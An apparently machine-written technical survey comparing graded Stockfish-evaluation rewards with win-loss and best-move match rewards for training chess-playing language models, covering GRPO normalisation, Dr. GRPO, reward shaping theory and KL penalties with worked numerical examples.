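# Graded engine-evaluation rewards versus sparse win-loss rewards for chess-playing models

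## Engine scores, game results and the three rewards built from them

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its actions and adjusting it so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The score is called the reward. In chess, the obvious reward is the result of the game. A trainer can also reward each move as soon as the model plays it, using scores from an engine, a program that plays better than any human and assigns a number to every position. Developers of specialised chess networks have worked with both kinds of reward. More recently, researchers have applied engine-based rewards to language models, which write their moves as text.

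An engine score is available at every move, while the game result comes only once, after dozens of moves. However, the result records whether the player achieved the goal of winning, and the engine score is only another program's estimate.

### How an engine scores a position

Most studies in this field use Stockfish, an open-source engine that dominates computer chess tournaments. It scores a position by searching through possible continuations and using a neural network to evaluate the positions where the search stops.

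Stockfish's developers explain its search using minimax, in which each side picks the move that leaves it best off after the opponent's best reply. The engine looks one half-move ahead, then two, then three, and the number of half-moves is the depth of the search. A chess player has 20 legal moves at the start and usually more later, so a complete search can reach a depth of only about eight or ten, even at millions of positions a second. Stockfish gets much further by dropping branches that look poor and following forcing moves, such as checks, for longer. At high depths it considers only about 1.5 moves per half-move on average. It therefore misses some short checkmates that a complete search would find, as its developers acknowledge, and even a score from depth 50 is an estimate.

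The other ingredient is the value of a position taken by itself. Until 2020, Stockfish calculated this value from chess concepts that experts had written into the program. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* announced a small neural network to replace that calculation, which the developers had trained on evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth. The network estimates from the board alone roughly what a moderate search would have returned, and a new search then builds on those estimates. For Stockfish 19, the developers rescored all their training positions with a network from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learns by playing against itself. Engine scores and game results are therefore not wholly separate sources of knowledge, because Stockfish's scores now reflect some of what Leela's network learned from finished games.

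Engines traditionally report their scores in centipawns. Lichess, a free chess website whose games and puzzles supply much of the data in this field, defines a centipawn in its *Frequently Asked Questions* as one hundredth of a pawn. A score of +100 therefore means an advantage worth one pawn. Since version 15.1, however, Stockfish has tied its scale to the chance of winning rather than to material, so its centipawns are no longer literally hundredths of a pawn.

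### From centipawns to a win probability

Raw centipawns make an awkward reward, because the same loss matters a great deal in one position and hardly at all in another. Lichess gives the example of 300 centipawns: losing that much in an equal position is a major blunder, while losing it in a game already won changes almost nothing. The site therefore converts centipawns to a winning percentage, and Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, adopted the same formula to label the positions on which they trained their chess networks:

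win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

This is a logistic curve, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. A score of 0 gives 50%, +100 gives 59.1%, +300 gives 75%, +600 gives 90% and +900 gives 96.5%. A 300-centipawn drop therefore takes 25 percentage points from a player at 0 but only about six from a player at +900. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a centipawn score. Ruoss and colleagues set all those cases to 100%, so a mate in one and a mate in twelve get the same value.

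Lichess derived the constant from real games, using players rated 2300 as the benchmark, so the 59% applies to strong human players. Two engines, or two language models that blunder every few moves, would convert the same advantage at a different rate.

A position scored at 0 between two strong engines will almost certainly end in a draw, so each side's chance of winning is far below 50%. The 50% figure makes sense only as an expected score, which is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. According to LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020), AlphaZero (DeepMind's self-taught chess program) and early versions of Leela counted a draw as half a win, so their output was an expected score. A community post on Lichess, *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, also treats the Lichess formula's output as an expected score and compares it with about 4,500 games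 by strong players. Most papers on chess training still use the term "win probability".

### One position under three rewards

An outcome reward comes only at the end of the game, for instance 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Every move in the game gets that same reward.

A match reward is 1 if the model picks the one move designated as best, and 0 otherwise. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, took the designated move from Lichess puzzle solutions.

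A graded reward gives any legal move partial credit based on its engine evaluation. *VAM* (2026), a chess study of how language models explore during training, compares three ways to calculate it: the expected score, the probability of winning, and the move's rank among the legal moves. The choice between the first two matters most when the player has the worse position. A move that leads to a certain draw and one that leads to a certain loss both have a winning probability of 0, but their expected scores are 0.5 and 0.

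Ruoss and colleagues illustrate their labelling with a position where Stockfish gives White 62% for moving the queen to f3, 53% for the pawn move e4 and 48% for the pawn move e3. The table treats these three as the only legal moves. The centipawn values come from inverting the formula.

| Move | Engine evaluation | Outcome reward | Match reward | Graded reward (win probability) | Graded reward (rank) |
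|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen to f3 | 62% (+133) | 1, 0.5 or 0 after the game | 1 | 0.62 | 1 |
| Pawn to e4 | 53% (+33) | 1, 0.5 or 0 after the game | 0 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| Pawn to e3 | 48% (−22) | 1, 0.5 or 0 after the game | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |

Under the outcome reward, the weakest move can receive the highest reward if the opponent blunders afterwards, and only averaging over many games corrects this. The match reward gives e4 and e3 the same reward. The win-probability reward preserves both the order of the moves and the distances between them. The rank reward preserves the order but spaces the moves evenly, so the small gap between e3 and e4 counts as much as the larger gap between e4 and the queen move.

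### What "sparse" means in language-model studies

In the older literature on game-playing programs, a sparse reward normally means one given at the end of the game. Most papers on language models and chess use the term for the match reward instead. Hwang and colleagues, for example, define their "sparse" reward as a match between the predicted move and the optimal one, and their "dense" reward as a win probability. This usage comes from mathematics, where rewarding correct final answers has worked well. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model this way in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Matching a reference move in chess is only a proxy for the goal, whereas the correct answer to a mathematics problem is the goal itself.

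An engine has usually chosen or checked the reference move as well. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly wider match reward, given for any of Stockfish's top three moves. Lichess uses winning chances calculated from Stockfish's scores to check that a puzzle has only one winning answer, which makes puzzles fairly well suited to a match reward. In ordinary positions two moves are often equally good, and Ruoss and colleagues broke such ties arbitrarily when they labelled the best move. A match reward built on those labels would give 1 for one good move and 0 for another that is equally good.

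A language-model study that reports "dense against sparse" is usually comparing two ways of using engine knowledge, so its findings cannot settle how engine scores compare with game results as rewards. Liu and colleagues give two reasons for rewarding single moves. Their Stockfish analysis searches to a depth of 20, so a good score already reflects later moves, and they lacked the computing resources to train on long sequences such as whole games of self-play.

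### Policy, critic and the GRPO update

The policy is the model's rule for choosing moves. In a language model, it consists of the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token, or piece of text, and training changes those probabilities. To determine whether to reinforce an answer, the training method needs a baseline, an estimate of the reward the model would ordinarily get. Actor-critic methods train a second network, the critic, to predict this reward. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), another chess study, notes that training the critic can be unstable and require a lot of compute, which is why newer methods do without it.

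The newer method in most of the chess work is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It samples several answers to the same prompt, here the same chess position, and uses their average reward as the baseline. Liu and colleagues sampled eight answers per position. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement-learning techniques for language models, gives the formula for the advantage of answer *i*:

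advantage of answer *i* = (reward of answer *i* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in the answer receives the same advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in answers with a negative advantage. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain from large changes in probability. With the settings of Liu and colleagues, a token in an answer with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 28%, and a token in an answer with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by 20%.

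Suppose the model samples each of the three moves above once. The match rewards are 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.47, so the queen move gets an advantage of +1.41 and the two pawn moves get −0.71 each. The win-probability rewards of 0.62, 0.53 and 0.48 give advantages of +1.32 for the queen move, −0.23 for e4 and −1.09 for e3. Both rewards push the model towards the queen move, but the graded one pushes it away from e3 nearly five times as hard as from e4.

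Dividing by the standard deviation has side effects that matter when comparing the rewards. If all the answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the position. *OR Else* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in such cases. If nearly all the answers fail, the rare success counts for more. Under a match reward, one success in eight earns an advantage of 2.65, while each of four successes in eight earns 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, describes this extra weight on questions that a model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

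With graded rewards, the division also removes the absolute size of the differences between the engine's scores. Rewards of 0.52, 0.53 and 0.54 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80: −1.22, 0 and +1.22. A difference of one percentage point, which may be just noise in a short search, can then change the policy as much as the difference between a good move and a blunder. The effect is often weaker in practice because the formula uses the total reward, which includes more than the engine's score. Hwang and colleagues add smaller rewards for correct formatting and for answering in English, and Liu and colleagues add them for formatting and for legal moves. When answers in a group differ on those points, the spread of total rewards widens.

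GRPO drops the critic that learns alongside the policy. Hwang and colleagues still use a critic in another sense, a fixed network from Ruoss and colleagues that supplies the graded reward by predicting Stockfish's win probabilities. Those probabilities are Stockfish's evaluations converted to a scale that Lichess fitted to human games.

### How studies measure playing strength

Puzzle accuracy is the share of test puzzles that a model solves. Ruoss et al. and Liu et al. require the model to find every move of the solution, while other studies count a single move. The two methods can give very different scores. A model that finds each move 80% of the time, independently, would solve only 51% of puzzles in which it must find three moves.

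Average centipawn loss is the mean difference between the engine's scores for its best moves and its scores for the moves played. In the position above, e4 loses 100 centipawns and e3 loses 155. If Stockfish calculates this measure for a model trained on Stockfish's scores, the same engine is used for both training and evaluation.

Elo ratings predict match scores from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 76%. The ratings are calculated from actual games, but a rating has meaning only within its pool of opponents. Lichess uses a related system, Glicko-2, so the "Lichess Elo" in many papers is not the same as an Elo rating from a chess federation.

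Research on these rewards addresses two questions. The first is whether graded rewards help a model learn chess faster than rewards for winning or for matching a single best move. The second is whether graded rewards teach the model to win or to reproduce the engine's errors and the quirks of its scoring scale.

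## Theory: why graded scores give a learner more to work with

A chess game lasts about 40 moves for each player, and an outcome reward scores all of a player's moves by the game's single result. Working out which moves deserve the credit or blame is called credit assignment. If a player makes 39 sound moves and one losing blunder, the learner can identify the blunder only by comparing many games.

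### How many games one move costs

Suppose a player can choose between a move that wins 52.5% of the time and one that wins 47.5% of the time. The gap of 0.05 is worth about half a pawn on the Lichess scale when the position is otherwise equal. If wins (1) and losses (0) are about equally common, results have a standard deviation of 0.5. After *n* games with each move, the difference between the two averages has this standard error:

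standard error = √(0.5² / n + 0.5² / n) = √(0.5 / n)

The gap of 0.05 equals two standard errors at 800 games per move, or 1,600 games to compare two moves in one position. Even then, the measured difference falls short of two standard errors half the time. Raising the chance of passing that mark to 80% takes about 1,600 games per move. The number of games needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a gap of 0.01 equals two standard errors at 20,000 games per move. Draws make results less variable. If half the games are drawn, the gap of 0.05 equals two standard errors at 400 games per move.

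In practice, no one trains a model by running this experiment. The same 800 games also contain evidence about tens of thousands of other moves, and a network applies what it learns to similar positions. But the same position rarely occurs twice after the opening. The figure of 800 shows how little one result reveals about one move and does not predict how long training will take.

An engine estimates the value of each move in a single query, but its estimate may be biased, and repeating the query will not remove the bias. Its typical error can still be compared with that of win-loss results. An engine that misjudges the gap between two moves by 0.05 is about as accurate as 200 games with each move. An error of 0.02 is equivalent to 1,250 games per move, and an error of 0.1 to only 50, so an inaccurate engine loses much of its advantage over game results.

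The robotics researcher Eric Jang ran into the credit problem when he rebuilt AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. He says in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang* that he first trained his network to imitate the moves of whichever side had won, and its win rate against KataGo, a strong open-source program, stalled at about 50%. To explain why, he gives the example of 100 games of 300 moves each between equal players, where a single better-than-usual move decides one game and chance decides the others. The winners make about 15,000 moves in total, and training treats them all alike, so the one useful example is lost among the rest. He adds that the method could still learn something from millions of games, given a suitable baseline.

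Jang also said in the interview that the variance of the update grows with the square of the game's length, but *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* (Jang, 2026) limits this to the worst case. The update for a whole game is a sum with one term per move, and the game's result multiplies every term. For 40 moves, the variance of that sum includes 40 variances and the covariances of 780 pairs of moves. It grows with the square of the length only if the terms tend to push in the same direction. A reward for each move reduces the variance because, when updating on a move, the learner can ignore earlier rewards, which that move could not have affected.

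Language-model studies that reward single moves simplify the problem further by treating each position as a separate task, so a move receives no credit or blame for what happens later in the game. But assigning credit within the answer is still difficult. GRPO gives every token the same advantage, so even a precise engine score does not show which line of a written analysis led to the good move.

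### How often a match reward teaches anything

A match reward also avoids sharing one result among 40 moves, but it has a different weakness: GRPO learns nothing from a group whose answers all earn the same reward. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such a group silent. If the model finds the best move with probability *p* and samples *G* answers independently, then

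probability of a silent group = p^G + (1 − p)^G

The first term covers groups whose answers are all right, and the second covers groups whose answers are all wrong. With eight samples per group and a 3% chance of finding the best move, only 22% of groups contain a right answer. With a 30% chance, about 94% of groups contain both right and wrong answers. A model with a 3% chance would need 94 samples per position to reach that share.

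Real training sets are less favourable than these figures suggest, because a model's chance of success varies between positions. Suppose a model averages 3% because it finds the best move 30% of the time in a tenth of the positions and never in the others. Only 9% of its groups then contain both successes and failures. Bay and Yearick found a similar spread across 215,608 mathematics problems that the language model Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. With eight samples per problem, 44% of the problems would give no signal on average. With 64 samples, the share would still be 17%, largely because the model had solved some problems every time and others never.

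Among the groups that produce an update, its size varies much less. For a reward of 0 or 1, Bay and Yearick prove that the size of the update is the standard deviation of the rewards multiplied by the contrast between the right and wrong answers. One right answer in eight gives a standard deviation of 0.33, and four give 0.5. A match reward is therefore slow for a weak model mainly because usable groups are rare. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that in a GRPO run with eight samples, hard prompts contributed to an average of 2.14 training steps, compared with 5.26 for easy ones.

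A format bonus can hide the problem. Suppose all eight answers miss the best move, but six earn a bonus of 0.1 for correct formatting. Those six get an advantage of +0.58 and the other two get −1.73. The whole gradient then comes from the bonus, and because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a bonus of 1 would give the same advantages. The update also makes the moves in the six well-formatted answers more likely, whatever their quality. If formatting is unrelated to the choice of move, these effects cancel out over many groups, but they add noise to each update.

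Trainers can discard groups whose answers all receive the same reward and sample again, as a variant of GRPO called DAPO does. This avoids wasted updates, but generating the discarded answers still takes compute. At a 3% success rate, a trainer must sample an average of 4.6 groups, or 37 answers, for each usable group.

### What a graded reward adds

Under a graded reward, a group produces a gradient whenever it contains two moves with different scores. If a model plays its most likely move 60% of the time, the best move 3% of the time, and other moves otherwise, the chance that all eight samples are the most likely move is 0.6^8, or 1.7%. About 98% of groups therefore contain at least two different moves, compared with the 22% that contain the best one. Nearly all of those 98% produce a gradient. The exceptions are groups in which the different moves have the same score, for instance when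 they all force checkmate.

With graded scores, a weak model can improve in stages. It can learn to prefer a harmless move to a blunder, and a good move to a harmless one, long before it finds the best move. The match reward gives no credit for these intermediate steps.

A graded reward still has no effect if the model always proposes the same move. If the most likely move's probability rises to 97%, all eight samples are identical in 78% of groups, and the model learns nothing about the alternatives from those groups. It may settle on the second-best move because it no longer tries the best one. *VAM* addresses this sampling problem by listing the allowed moves in the prompt. If the engine's top move does not appear among the samples, the method removes the moves already tried from the list and samples again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

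### Small gaps and the standard deviation

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which erases the absolute size of score gaps and can greatly amplify trivial ones. A group with four answers at 0.97 and four at 0.96 gets advantages of +1 and −1, and so does a group with four at 0.90 and four at 0.10. The standard deviations are 0.005 and 0.4, so the division multiplies the first group's differences by 200 and the second group's by only 2.5.

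*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two samples, the division keeps only the sign of the difference. The model learns which of the two moves scored higher, but not by how much.

A match reward has less of this problem, because its standard deviation cannot be arbitrarily small unless it is zero. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that with eight samples and rewards of 0 or 1, the scaling factor in usable groups stays within a factor of 1.51 of a constant. The paper studies recommendation systems, where an answer can earn a fraction of a point for each person who agrees with it. With these rewards, dividing by the standard deviation can give one vote out of 40 the same weight as a unanimous verdict. The paper describes this 40-fold amplification as a worst case, not a typical one. One training run with fractional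 rewards broke down after about 850 steps, but another succeeded after the researchers controlled the length of the answers.

Errors in the critic make small gaps a bigger problem. Suppose its error on each move has a standard deviation of 0.02 and is independent across moves. When two moves truly differ by 0.01, the critic puts them in the wrong order 36% of the time. When they differ by 0.8, it almost never does. GRPO makes a full-sized update in both cases. A fixed critic also makes the same error every time it scores the same move in the same position, so taking more samples from that position does not average the error out.

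*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a general version of this result. If rewards contain noise, the minimum error in GRPO's update for a prompt is inversely proportional to the variance of that prompt's rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the effect on chat responses, using a learned reward model that gives noisy, graded scores. Removing the division raised the trained model's win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark from 57% to 61%. In mathematics, with exact rewards of 0 or 1, removing it made little difference. The paper argues that the division helps when scores are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together.

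Engine scores could fall on either side of that line. A deep Stockfish search is likely to be less noisy than a small network that predicts Stockfish's scores. A chess puzzle also has one winning answer, so a group that contains it usually has a wide spread of scores. But a weak model will often produce groups of eight failed answers. If they all leave the player almost equally lost, GRPO turns the tiny differences between them into full-sized updates. So some of the extra 76% of groups that a graded reward makes usable in the example above may teach the model little of value.

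The rank reward's even spacing creates a similar distortion before GRPO is applied. *VAM* breaks ties by a fixed rule, so two equally good moves can get different rewards.

### When a format bonus outweighs the chess

A format bonus can also drown out a small difference between moves. Take the group with four answers at 0.97 and four at 0.96, and suppose two answers in each set earn a bonus of 0.1. The total rewards and advantages are:

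| Move score | Format bonus | Total reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.1 | 1.07 | +1.09 |
| 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 | −0.90 |
| 0.96 | 0.1 | 1.06 | +0.90 |
| 0.96 | 0 | 0.96 | −1.09 |

A move's advantage is positive if its formatting is correct and negative if it isn't, regardless of which move is better. Formatting accounts for 99% of the variance. The better move's advantage averages only +0.10, a tenth of what it was without the formatting bonus. This agrees with the rule in *Two is better than one* (2026) that the weaker signal loses influence in proportion to the ratio of the two standard deviations, which here are 0.05 for formatting and 0.005 for move quality.

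*GDPO* (2026) proposes normalising each reward separately before adding them together. In its experiments on tool use, the model learned both the format and the correct answers better than with ordinary GRPO. For a graded chess reward, this would restore the 0.01 gap to full strength, but also any error in it. The same happens without GDPO once the model has learned the format. Every answer then earns the format bonus, which drops out when GRPO subtracts the mean, so the small gap again produces advantages of +1 and −1.

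### What Dr. GRPO changes

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) proposes a simpler remedy called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It subtracts the group's mean, as GRPO does, but does not divide by the standard deviation. The table compares the two methods for groups of eight answers without a format bonus.

| Rewards in the group | GRPO advantages | Dr. GRPO advantages |
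|---|---|---|
| Graded: four at 0.97, four at 0.96 | +1 and −1 | +0.005 and −0.005 |
| Graded: four at 0.90, four at 0.10 | +1 and −1 | +0.4 and −0.4 |
| Match: four hits, four misses | +1 and −1 | +0.5 and −0.5 |
| Match: one hit, seven misses | +2.65 and −0.38 | +0.875 and −0.125 |
| Match: eight misses | 0 | 0 |

With Dr. GRPO, the important choice has 80 times as much effect on the policy as the trivial one. Groups whose scores are all equal still provide no learning signal, and in the group with scores of 0.97 and 0.96, a 0.1 format bonus still counts ten times as much as the difference in chess scores. Across the whole training set, though, the bonus matters much less, because it produces advantages of about 0.05, compared with 0.4 for an important choice.

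Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the length of the answer. Ordinary GRPO penalizes each token of a wrong 1,000-token answer a tenth as much as each token of a wrong 100-token answer, so the model has an incentive to write longer answers when it is wrong. When Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter and kept accuracy at a similar level. This matters for chess models that write out their reasoning before choosing a move. But the experiment used rewards of 0 or 1, so it did not test the method's main attraction for graded chess rewards.

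Removing the division can also slow learning on hard prompts. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick with 6,000 simplified prompts, GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest quarter to 99%, while Dr. GRPO reached 88% in the same number of steps. GRPO gives extra weight to rare successes, which helps a model trained with a match reward learn difficult positions. With a graded reward, the division also adds weight to positions where the choice of move matters little.

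A trainer could instead divide by a single standard deviation calculated over the whole batch of positions. This controls the overall size of the update and preserves the relative sizes of the gaps. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* reports that its fractional reward kept improving under batch-level scaling, although scaling by group gave better results on one of its small models.

### How tree search turns results into advice on each move

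A program can also create its own scores for moves. In Monte Carlo tree search, it explores many continuations from the current position and uses a neural network to evaluate the positions it reaches. It devotes more of its search to moves that score well. The policy then learns to predict how often the search visited each move, so a player's 40 moves in a game provide 40 training targets instead of one shared result.

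The result of the game still matters because the network that evaluates positions learns to predict it. That network combines evidence from many games and similar positions, and the search uses its evaluations to choose a move. AlphaZero learned chess this way from game results alone. Stockfish's scores serve much the same purpose for a language model, except that Stockfish does the searching instead of the model.

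Jang warns in the interview that the search can recommend worse moves than the policy would have chosen, either because the network misjudges positions or because the search explores too few continuations. The Dwarkesh Podcast episode page therefore overstates the case when it describes the search as suggesting "a strictly better action every single move". Search removes much of the noise in a game result, but it can introduce bias in the same way as an engine.

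### From usable groups to faster learning

The numbers of games, the shares of usable groups and the sizes of the advantages are calculated from assumptions, such as that answers are independent and that the chance of success is as stated. If the assumptions hold, these figures give good reason to expect a graded reward to help a weak model early in training. Experiments are needed to measure how much faster the model learns, because a large update may teach nothing that transfers to new positions. They are also needed to test whether Dr. GRPO suits graded chess rewards better than GRPO, with the learning rate tuned separately for each method.

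Experiments outside chess show that more detailed feedback does not always produce better results. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) compared a sparse reward for correct answers with guidance from a larger model on every token. On a standard set of mathematics problems, a small model scored 75.9% with the sparse reward and 79.3% with guidance from a larger model already trained with reinforcement learning. Guidance from the same larger model before that training gave worse results than the sparse reward. Both versions of the larger model gave equally detailed feedback, so the difference came from the quality of the feedback.

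## Theory: when a higher engine score means a better chance of winning

A graded reward gives a weak model more to learn from, but it also changes the goal. The model learns to make moves that the engine rates highly, which may not be the moves that would win most often. The two goals provably coincide in one case, when the trainer keeps the outcome reward and adds the engine's scores to it in a particular form.

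### Adding engine scores without changing the goal

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which kinds of reward shaping leave the best policy unchanged. The extra reward for going from position *s* to position *s′* must have the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ (phi) can be any function that assigns a number to each position, such as an engine's evaluation. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. Adding an extra reward of this form does not change which policies are optimal. No other form guarantees this for every task.

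*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the paper, sets out the proof. Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward for taking action *a* in position *s* and playing optimally afterwards. Adding F changes that total to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a position, the best action stays the best. Adding F also subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every other policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

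The proof does not require Φ to be accurate. An engine that misjudges positions may slow learning but cannot change which policy is best. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with Φ as its initial estimates and receives only the original reward. The engine's evaluation is therefore a starting guess that game results can later correct. Klassen adds that a perfect guess would make learning easy, because every position would then have a value of zero with the extra rewards.

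Other forms of extra reward can teach the wrong behaviour. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, cited by Klassen, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle received a reward for riding towards its destination but no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

Chess has no natural discount, so γ is normally 1. The guarantee then also requires that every game eventually ends and that Φ is zero once it has ended. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example where Φ is not zero at the end. One ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without discounting, the shaped rewards are 1,000 and 110, so the learner prefers the worse ending.

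This matters for chess if the trainer stops long games at a fixed move number. The position at that point counts as an ending, so its potential must also be zero. If the trainer uses the engine's evaluation instead, the model learns to reach positions that the engine rates highly at the cutoff.

### A game in five scores

Suppose the learner's win probability in a short game is 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.9, then 1, where the last number is the actual result. If each reward equals the change in this value, the rewards are +0.1, −0.2, +0.5 and +0.1, which sum to 0.5. The intermediate values cancel, or telescope, leaving only the result minus the starting value. A loss from the same start would total −0.5. The starting value is the same whatever the learner does, so the policy with the highest total also has the best results.

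This reward fits the theorem even though it has no separate reward for winning. With Φ set to zero at the end of the game, the last shaping reward is 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. Adding the outcome reward of 1 gives the same +0.1.

Errors in the engine's scores also cancel. If the engine had scored the third position at 0.8 instead of 0.4, the changes would be +0.1, +0.2, +0.1 and +0.1, which still sum to 0.5. This cancellation fails if the trainer rewards gains and ignores losses, as in the bicycle experiment. The original game would then earn 0.7, while a game that rose steadily from 0.5 to 1 would earn 0.5, so the model would earn more reward by giving away an advantage and winning it back.

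The guarantee limits how much shaping can help. From any position onwards, the rewards sum to the final result minus the value of that position, so their total contains as much luck as the result. If a trainer ran GRPO on whole games from one starting position, shaping would change nothing, because it would subtract the same 0.5 from every total. Shaping helps methods that score each move using the next reward plus an estimate of later rewards.

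A trainer can remove most of the luck by crediting each move only with the next change in score, but then later rewards no longer cancel the engine's error. In the theorem, a learner that ignores all later rewards has a γ of 0, which reduces the formula to −Φ(s). That value is the same for every move from a given position, so it can't help the learner choose between them. The theorem therefore doesn't cover, for such a learner, a reward that distinguishes moves by their engine scores.

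### When the trainer scores only the learner's moves

Both players in a chess game may be learning. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) extends the theorem to games with any number of players. Each player may have a different potential, as long as it is zero at the end of the game. The extra rewards then preserve every Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can do better by changing policy alone. In chess, perfect play by both sides is an equilibrium. Two models could use different engines for their potentials without changing the equilibria, though the theorem does not guarantee that training will reach one.

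The sum telescopes only if it includes the changes caused by both players. Suppose the learner has Black in the example game, so the opponent makes the first and third moves. The changes divide as follows:

| Move | Win probability for the learner | Change | Reward if the trainer scores only the learner's moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | 0.5 to 0.6 | +0.1 | none |
| Learner | 0.6 to 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
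| Opponent | 0.4 to 0.9 | +0.5 | none |
| Learner | 0.9 to 1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Total | | +0.5 | −0.1 |

The learner wins but receives a reward of −0.1. It would receive 0 for a draw without mistakes, so the reward is higher for that draw than for this win.

The learner gains 0.1 on the last move because the engine corrects its earlier estimate. With exact values, a player's own move can never raise the score, because the score before the move already assumes the best move. The sum of the learner's changes would then measure how much its mistakes would lower its result against a perfect opponent. An outcome reward instead measures how well the learner does against its actual opponent.

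These goals conflict when a slightly inferior move sets a trap. Suppose a safe move keeps the model at 0.50. The trap leads to 0.45 if the opponent replies correctly and 0.95 if the opponent errs, which happens 60% of the time. Its average value is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.75. An outcome reward trains the model to set the trap, while an engine score for its own move trains it to avoid the trap, which scores 0.05 lower than the safe move.

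Preferring traps helps only while the opponent keeps falling for them. A policy trained on results against one weak program may do badly against a stronger one, and the engine-based policy is less likely to. In self-play, the conflict shrinks as the opponent learns the correct replies.

### When training covers one move at a time

Most language-model studies treat each position as a separate task, so no later result can correct the engine's score.

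Exact scores are enough to teach perfect play. The value of a position equals the value of its best move, so a player who always chooses the top-scoring move never lowers the value of their position.

Under GRPO, rewarding the new position's score has the same effect as rewarding the change from the old score, because the old score is the same for every answer in the group. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* describes the change in centipawns as γV(s′) − V(s), where γ is 1 and V is the engine's evaluation. This has the same form as the shaping formula, but the engine's score replaces the game result instead of being added to it, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

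With an approximate critic, the best policy under the reward is to play the move the critic scores highest, even when another move is better. If two moves have true values of 0.60 and 0.55 but the critic scores them at 0.58 and 0.61, training favours the second. If the critic's errors never exceed ε, the move it scores highest can be at most 2ε worse than the best move, because the critic may overrate the chosen move by ε and underrate the best one by ε. An error limit of 0.01 therefore allows a loss of up to 0.02 per move, or 0.8 over 40 moves.

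Choosing the highest score also favours moves that the critic overrates. Suppose 30 moves are equally good and the critic's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The top-scoring move will appear, on average, about 0.04 better than it is. If the moves are equal, this doesn't affect the chance of winning, but if one is slightly better, an overrated move can still score higher.

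Even an accurate engine score may not match the winning chances of the player who has to finish the game. Suppose an engine scores a sacrifice at 0.95 because it wins by force after ten precise moves, and a quiet move at 0.85. A model that would misplay the attack might score only 0.40 on average after the sacrifice and 0.70 after the quiet move. Rewarding the model with the engine's score for that one move teaches it to sacrifice, while rewarding it for the game's outcome teaches it to play the quiet move until it can handle the attack.

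### What a penalty for leaving the reference model does

GRPO often includes a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually a copy of the model before reinforcement learning. For a single position, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) log(π(a) / π_ref(a))

π(a) is the policy's probability of move *a*, π_ref(a) is the reference model's probability, and r(a) is the reward. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

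To find the best policy, take the derivative with respect to each π(a). The probabilities must add up to 1, so at the maximum all these derivatives equal the same constant λ:

r(a) − β log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) − β = λ

Solving for π(a) gives

π*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r(a) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. The optimum therefore multiplies the reference model's odds between two moves by exp(gap / β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards. The table gives that multiplier for several values.

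| β | Gap of 0.002 | Gap of 0.01 | Gap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.65 |
| 0.01 | 1.22 | 2.72 | 148 |
| 0.001 | 7.4 | 22,000 | 5 × 10²¹ |

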